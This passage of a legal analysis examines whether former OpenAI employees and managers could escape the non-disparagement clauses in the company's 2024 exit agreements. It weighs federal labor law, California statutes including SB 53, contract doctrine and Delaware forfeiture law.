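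The Board disagreed and overruled a line of earlier cases that had protected supervisors in Doss's position. It held that an employer may fire a supervisor for taking part in union or other concerted activity, even if it illegally fires employees at the same time. But an employer may not fire a supervisor for giving unfavorable testimony at a Board hearing or in a grievance proceeding under a union contract, for refusing to commit an unfair labor practice, or for failing to prevent a union from forming. The Board explained that such firings interfere with employees' rights. The decision had critics from the start. *The NLRB and the Discharge of Supervisors* (Bethel, 1982) called it "questionable reform" in its subtitle.

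Abruzzo applied *Parker-Robb* to severance agreements in two ways. First, she wrote that an employer would break the law by retaliating against a supervisor who refused to offer employees an unlawfully broad agreement. This follows quite directly from the 1982 decision, since making the offer would itself be an unfair labor practice. An OpenAI manager punished for refusing to give the exit papers to a departing engineer would have had a good claim.

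She also believed that offering a supervisor an agreement could be unlawful if, for example, the agreement was meant to keep them from taking part in a Board proceeding. This goes further than *Parker-Robb*, which was about dismissals, and she put it more tentatively. The later withdrawal of her memorandum did not affect *Parker-Robb*.

A former manager might argue that someone who has resigned is no longer "employed as a supervisor" and so should have the same rights as any other former employee. Abruzzo read *McLaren Macomb* broadly but still treated supervisors as generally unprotected, which suggests that this argument would be hard to win.

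None of this would have helped a manager who wanted to publicly criticize OpenAI's approach to AI risk. It probably wouldn't have protected a manager who questioned how the company treated safety researchers either, unless that treatment was itself an unfair labor practice. Doss, after all, had questioned how his employer treated his colleagues.

### When everyone gets the same form

The Board judges the offer of an agreement, so the same document can be unlawful when a company gives it to an engineer but fall outside the Act when the company gives it to the engineer's manager. The law firm Mintz advised employers that they could either write separate agreements for supervisors or use one form for everyone after carefully reviewing what it stops people from saying. A single form has to meet the stricter standard, or the company risks breaking the law whenever it offers the form to a departing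 employee whom the Act protects.

The Act's exclusion of some recipients would not have given OpenAI a defense to a charge about those it covered. While *McLaren Macomb* remained the law, a single protected engineer could have brought a case over the standard clauses. A former manager could have supported that case with evidence, and would have had a strong argument that OpenAI could not use the exit agreement to stop them.

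A ruling against OpenAI would not necessarily have released the manager from the clauses. The Board could have ordered OpenAI to stop using them with employees and to withdraw them from agreements employees had signed, but a supervisor's promise would normally have stayed in force. OpenAI might have dropped the clauses for everyone to keep its paperwork simple, but the Act would not have required it to.

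Whether the NLRA protected the signer matters most for former staff with mutual clauses, whom OpenAI did not promise to release. They were probably senior, and so more likely than other signers to have been supervisors or managerial employees. For them, California's rules would have been a better place to start than the NLRA, because some of those rules also protect managers.

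## What California law and contract law add

Several of California's limits on exit agreements apply to managers as well as the people they supervise. But these limits protect only particular kinds of speech, which usually don't include general criticism of a company's approach to AI risk. Under contract law, by contrast, if OpenAI never validly obtained the promise of silence, the signer could criticize anything.

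### Section 12964.5 of the Government Code

The California statute that the EA Forum commenter cited took its current form in October 2021. The case of Ifeoma Ozoma helped prompt the change. She said she had faced racial and other discrimination at Pinterest and feared that talking about it would bankrupt her because she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), explained that a 2018 law already barred employers from demanding silence about unlawful acts in exchange for a job, a raise or a bonus, but that law did not cover people who were leaving.

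The new version, enacted in the California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), covers "any agreement related to an employee's separation from employment". It exempts only negotiated settlements of certain claims, such as discrimination, that the employee has already filed. The section therefore covered OpenAI's exit agreement and the managers who signed it. People who left before 2022, when the new rules took effect, probably cannot use them.

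Under California law, an employer may not use an exit agreement to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. These include harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee has "reasonable cause to believe is unlawful", even if the employee is mistaken. The employee may speak to anyone, including a newspaper. If a non-disparagement clause restricts talk about workplace conditions, it must state that the signer may still discuss such conduct.

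The committee illustrated the limit of the protection with a restaurant. The owner could make staff promise not to badmouth the hamburgers, but could not stop them from revealing that the meat was spoiled and violated health codes. A former OpenAI employee who calls the company's safety research inadequate is, in effect, criticizing the product rather than reporting a violation. The EA Forum commenter reached the same conclusion, reasoning that criticism of unsafe research would qualify only if the speaker believed it amounted to something like criminal endangerment. The commenter thought complaints about harassment would definitely qualify and complaints about copyright probably would. The restaurant example supports the view on copyright, since it protects disclosure of a violation that harms customers rather than staff.

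The section may be stronger than the commenter thought, because a non-disparagement clause that omits the required sentence is itself a violation, and the statute makes any such provision unenforceable. An early draft of the bill banned exit clauses only "to the extent" that they silenced reports of unlawful conduct. Opponents asked whether that would cancel the whole clause or just part of it, and the bill's author removed the phrase. If OpenAI's agreement lacked the required sentence, a former employee could argue that the entire clause was unenforceable, including its ban on criticizing safety decisions. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the committee expected employers to remain free to ban criticism of lawful conduct.

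The employer must also notify departing employees of their right to consult a lawyer and give them a reasonable time to do so, at least five business days. OpenAI's seven days would normally include five business days, so the deadline may have just met the minimum. It is harder to call the deadline reasonable, because employees had to find a lawyer who could review a long and complex set of documents, often with millions of dollars at stake, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time. But proving the deadline too short might not have freed anyone to speak, because the section does not make a clause unenforceable for that reason.

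Federal law gives workers aged 40 or over more time if they are giving up age-discrimination claims, with at least 21 days to consider the agreement and seven days to change their minds, according to the law firm Shouse Law. They must also receive something they were not already entitled to. An employer that breaks these rules cannot enforce the waiver of age claims, but the promise not to criticize the company could still be enforceable.

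### Working conditions and whistleblowers

California Labor Code *Section 232.5* (2023) bars employers from requiring employees to sign away the right to disclose information about working conditions. Section 232 has a similar rule for wages. Unlike the NLRA, these sections protect someone who speaks only for themselves. A former researcher could use them to defend a public complaint about pay or how managers treated the safety team, but neither section allows anyone to reveal trade secrets.

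They also protect supervisors, as the California Court of Appeal's *Doe v. Google, Inc* (2020) illustrates. The lead plaintiff was a product manager who challenged Google's confidentiality rules under both federal and state law. Because he was a supervisor, a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board refused to pursue his claim that Google had fired him illegally. Google argued that federal labor law also displaced the state claims. The court disagreed, describing the state statutes as an "employee anti-gag rule", and allowed the claims to proceed. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Google's appeal, as reported in Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Google's Calif. NDA Bid*. The question may not be completely settled. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, still warns that federal law may displace section 232.5 when employees complain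 together about matters other than health or safety.

The plaintiffs had more trouble with the wording of Google's documents. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion* (2022), the San Francisco Superior Court refused to decide the speech and whistleblowing claims in their favor without a trial. Most versions of one policy had a disclaimer preserving the right to discuss pay and working conditions with colleagues, and Google's employment agreement allowed reports to government agencies. Similar exceptions in OpenAI's agreement would have made it harder to attack on its wording alone. The court did rule for the plaintiffs on competition, because Google's definition of confidential information was so broad that it effectively stopped people from working for competitors. That ruling would help a former OpenAI employee who wanted to join a competitor more than one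 who wanted to criticize the company.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, protects employees, including managers, who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It covers reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague who can investigate. It does not cover statements to the press or warnings about dangerous but legal conduct.

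California partly filled the second gap with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Its whistleblower rules, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bar developers of the most advanced AI models from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to involve a violation of law, but it must come from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that an AI model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the statute lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

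Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents qualify. This would include many safety team managers, but not an engineer whose work is unrelated to safety. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with suitable authority.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Vensure's *California Enacts New Safety and Disclose Requirements for AI Systems*, so it could not have helped anyone in May 2024. If OpenAI tried today to enforce an old exit agreement against someone who had reported a catastrophic risk, that person could invoke SB 53, but a court would first have to decide whether it protects former employees. Someone in Kokotajlo's position who wanted to explain publicly why he had lost confidence in the company would still need another argument.

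### Did OpenAI validly obtain the promise?

*Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, by the pseudonymous lawyer Vilfredo's Ghost, makes two contract arguments that apply whatever the signer wants to say. The first is that employees agreed when they joined to sign a general release, which doesn't normally restrict speech. They never agreed to a lifetime ban on criticism, and contract law generally doesn't let one party add surprise terms to a deal the other has already made.

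The actual clause was slightly better for employees than press reports suggested, because a "general release of claims" is hard to read as including a promise about speech. The clause also did not specify the release's terms. Another forum user, who was not a lawyer, pointed out that if OpenAI could put anything it liked in the release, employees would keep their units only if the company chose to offer acceptable terms.

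The second argument concerns consideration, the legal term for what each side gives in return for the other's promise. An employer can usually change the terms for someone who still works there, because it could end the job instead. Vested units are different because the employee has already earned them. According to Piper, the exit agreement described keeping those units as the consideration for signing. If the employee already had a right to the units, OpenAI was offering nothing new in return for the signature.

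OpenAI could not fully answer this argument by pointing to the release condition in the partnership papers, because that condition did not mention silence. A stronger reply would be that OpenAI honestly believed it could cancel the units, because courts often treat giving up a disputed claim as consideration, even if the claim would probably have failed.

Vilfredo's Ghost gave two caveats. First, the employment contract might define "general release" more broadly than usual, and a court would normally hold employees to that definition even if they hadn't read it. Courts sometimes protect people who had no real chance to negotiate, but Vilfredo's Ghost suspected that most OpenAI employees had too much bargaining power to use that defense. Second, OpenAI might have added a small benefit to the exit agreement. Courts don't generally ask whether the two sides of a bargain are equal in value,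 so a modest payment or a promise by OpenAI not to criticize the employee could be enough. Vilfredo's Ghost called the promise "the trick I would use".

These caveats explain why Vilfredo's Ghost thought people who had already signed "might be screwed", despite calling the agreement unenforceable. Those people may also have been able to argue economic duress. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a California appeals court accepted that argument and refused to hold a contractor to a release it had signed because a developer was withholding money owed to the contractor. A former OpenAI employee could make a similar claim, but would have to show that they had no reasonable alternative to signing. That would be harder for a well-paid engineer who could afford a lawyer than for the contractor, which was facing ruin.

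OpenAI's statements to recruits could also matter, as the EA Forum commenter suggested. If recruiters presented the units as pay and never mentioned a speech ban, taking the units away could be a breach of contract. The commenter wasn't sure whether merely threatening to take them away would count. OpenAI denied ever having cancelled anyone's vested units, so a former employee might have no lost equity to sue over. The recruiters' statements would probably be more useful as a defense if OpenAI tried to enforce the ban.

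### The case that this was standard practice

The best defense of OpenAI came from someone Mowshowitz described as a corporate lawyer, who drafts such agreements for a living. The lawyer, who contacted Mowshowitz before reading Vox's report on the leaked documents, thought most of what OpenAI had done was normal. The lawyer argued that anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a non-disparagement clause, and that anyone who agrees in advance to sign a release without consulting a lawyer has only themselves to blame.

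This is partly right. The committee analysis of California's 2021 bill accepted that employers often offer severance pay partly to protect their reputations, and noted that courts had enforced non-disparagement agreements in many contexts. But severance is usually new money, whereas employees had already earned their vested units. Piper also wrote that the other leading AI companies had no similar policy.

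Mowshowitz's contact also thought OpenAI had gone too far. The contact considered a seven-day deadline highly unusual, when 21 days would have been fairly typical, and thought it unfair to treat a "release of claims" as permission to impose a permanent speech ban and make people keep it secret. The second concession matters more because it is essentially Vilfredo's Ghost's first argument, made by someone who was trying to defend the company.

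### What the equity documents allowed

The partnership papers gave OpenAI several ways to pressure former employees, and the requirement to sign within 60 days was the easiest to challenge. A departing employee could have signed a plain release of claims, sent it to the company within that time, and argued that this was all the clause required. The seven-day deadline would not have changed this, because OpenAI could not shorten a contractual period by putting an earlier date on a form.

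OpenAI's power to cancel, at its "sole and absolute discretion", the units of anyone it dismissed looks more dangerous, but it did not apply to people who resigned. Mowshowitz also wrote that OpenAI claimed a right to buy back units at "fair market value", which it officially put at zero. A buyback at that price would have the same effect as cancellation. OpenAI would have trouble defending a value of zero when investors were paying large sums for the same units in tender offers.

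How far a court would let OpenAI use these powers depends partly on which state's law applies. California limits employers' ability to take back pay. Its definition of wages, quoted in the 2022 Google order, includes "all amounts for labor performed by employees of every description". Under section 206.5 of the Labor Code, an employer can't make someone give up a wage claim to receive wages already due. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let an employer keep a former employee's unvested stock because he had resigned before earning it. That reasoning suggests the court would have been less sympathetic to a company that took back vested stock.

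OpenAI could argue that its units were not wages, because they were interests in a partnership and no payment was due until the partnership distributed profits or the employee sold the units. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that stock options were not wages under California law, which would help the company. But California courts interpret forfeiture conditions strictly against the party that benefits from them, so OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that a "general release of claims" included a speech ban.

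Delaware, where OpenAI had organized its for-profit companies, is much more willing to enforce forfeitures. *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* concerned former partners of a financial firm whose partnership agreement let it withhold deferred payments if they competed with it within four years of leaving. A lower court found the condition unreasonable. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in January 2024, reasoning that the partners were free to compete and only gave up a benefit that was conditional on not competing. OpenAI could make the same argument about criticism, and its equity also came from a partnership.

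The comparison has an important weakness, because Cantor's partners had agreed in advance to a condition that clearly described what would make them forfeit the money. OpenAI's employees had agreed only to sign a release of claims. Delaware courts respect the wording of contracts, which could help the employees, since the terms they had already accepted did not mention criticism.

Section 925 of the Labor Code would probably have decided much of the dispute for an employee who lived and worked mainly in California. It lets them reject a contract term that would send their case to another state or deprive them of California's protections, if the employer required the term as a condition of employment. The section isn't limited to junior staff. In a 2020 case summarized by the law firm Proskauer, a sales supervisor used it against a clause that would have moved his case out of California. It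 doesn't apply when the employee's own lawyer negotiated the term. OpenAI might have argued that a dispute over units was about partnership rather than employment. A court could also have applied California law to the exit agreement and Delaware law to the partnership papers.

Exclusion from tender offers would have been harder to challenge under either state's law than cancellation of vested units, which takes away something the employee owns. On paper, an excluded person loses nothing, because they still own the units and might one day receive profits from them, even if they have no way to sell them. The partnership papers also gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in the offers.

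They could still argue that OpenAI had a duty to use its discretion in good faith, and that punishing someone for refusing an unlawful clause breached that duty. Courts in both states recognize such a duty but are reluctant to let it override a power the contract expressly grants. An exclusion that followed a complaint about working conditions might also count as retaliation under section 232.5. The motive would be hard to prove unless OpenAI put it in writing, as it did when it told one former employee that he could not sell unless he signed.

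### Did the May 2024 release bind OpenAI?

Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, doubted that OpenAI's letter to former employees was legally binding. He wrote that the former employees had given the company nothing in return for it, and that it was unclear whether its sender had the authority to change their contracts. He also noted that OpenAI had said only that it did not "intend" to enforce the clauses, which would leave it free to enforce them later.

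His first concern is probably less serious than it seems. Under section 1541 of California's Civil Code, a written release can end an obligation even if the other side gives nothing in return. OpenAI also told the press that it was "releasing" former employees. That is stronger than stating an intention, and it would make it hard for the company to claim that the sender acted without authority. Anyone who relied on the letter and criticized the company would have a further defense, because courts can enforce a promise that someone has reasonably relied on. OpenAI would have had little chance of winning a lawsuit against anyone who had received the letter.

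The promise never to cancel vested units differs a little because it concerns OpenAI's future conduct rather than an obligation it has ended. Employees still at the company could argue that they had stayed partly because of the promise. People who had already left would have to show they had relied on it in some other way, such as by passing up a chance to sell.

The letter did not mention tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it didn't expect this to change. Mowshowitz pointed out that this assurance did not cover people who had refused to sign something or had criticized the company. Anyone who still held units had a reason to be careful until they sold them.

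OpenAI's release also left out people with mutual non-disparagement clauses, who had the weakest contract arguments. OpenAI's promise not to disparage them is the kind of new benefit that Vilfredo's Ghost thought would make the agreement enforceable. They could still use California's protections for talk about working conditions and, if they had left recently enough, for reports of unlawful conduct. To criticize OpenAI's approach to AI safety more generally, they would have needed to negotiate their own release or find a flaw in their agreement.
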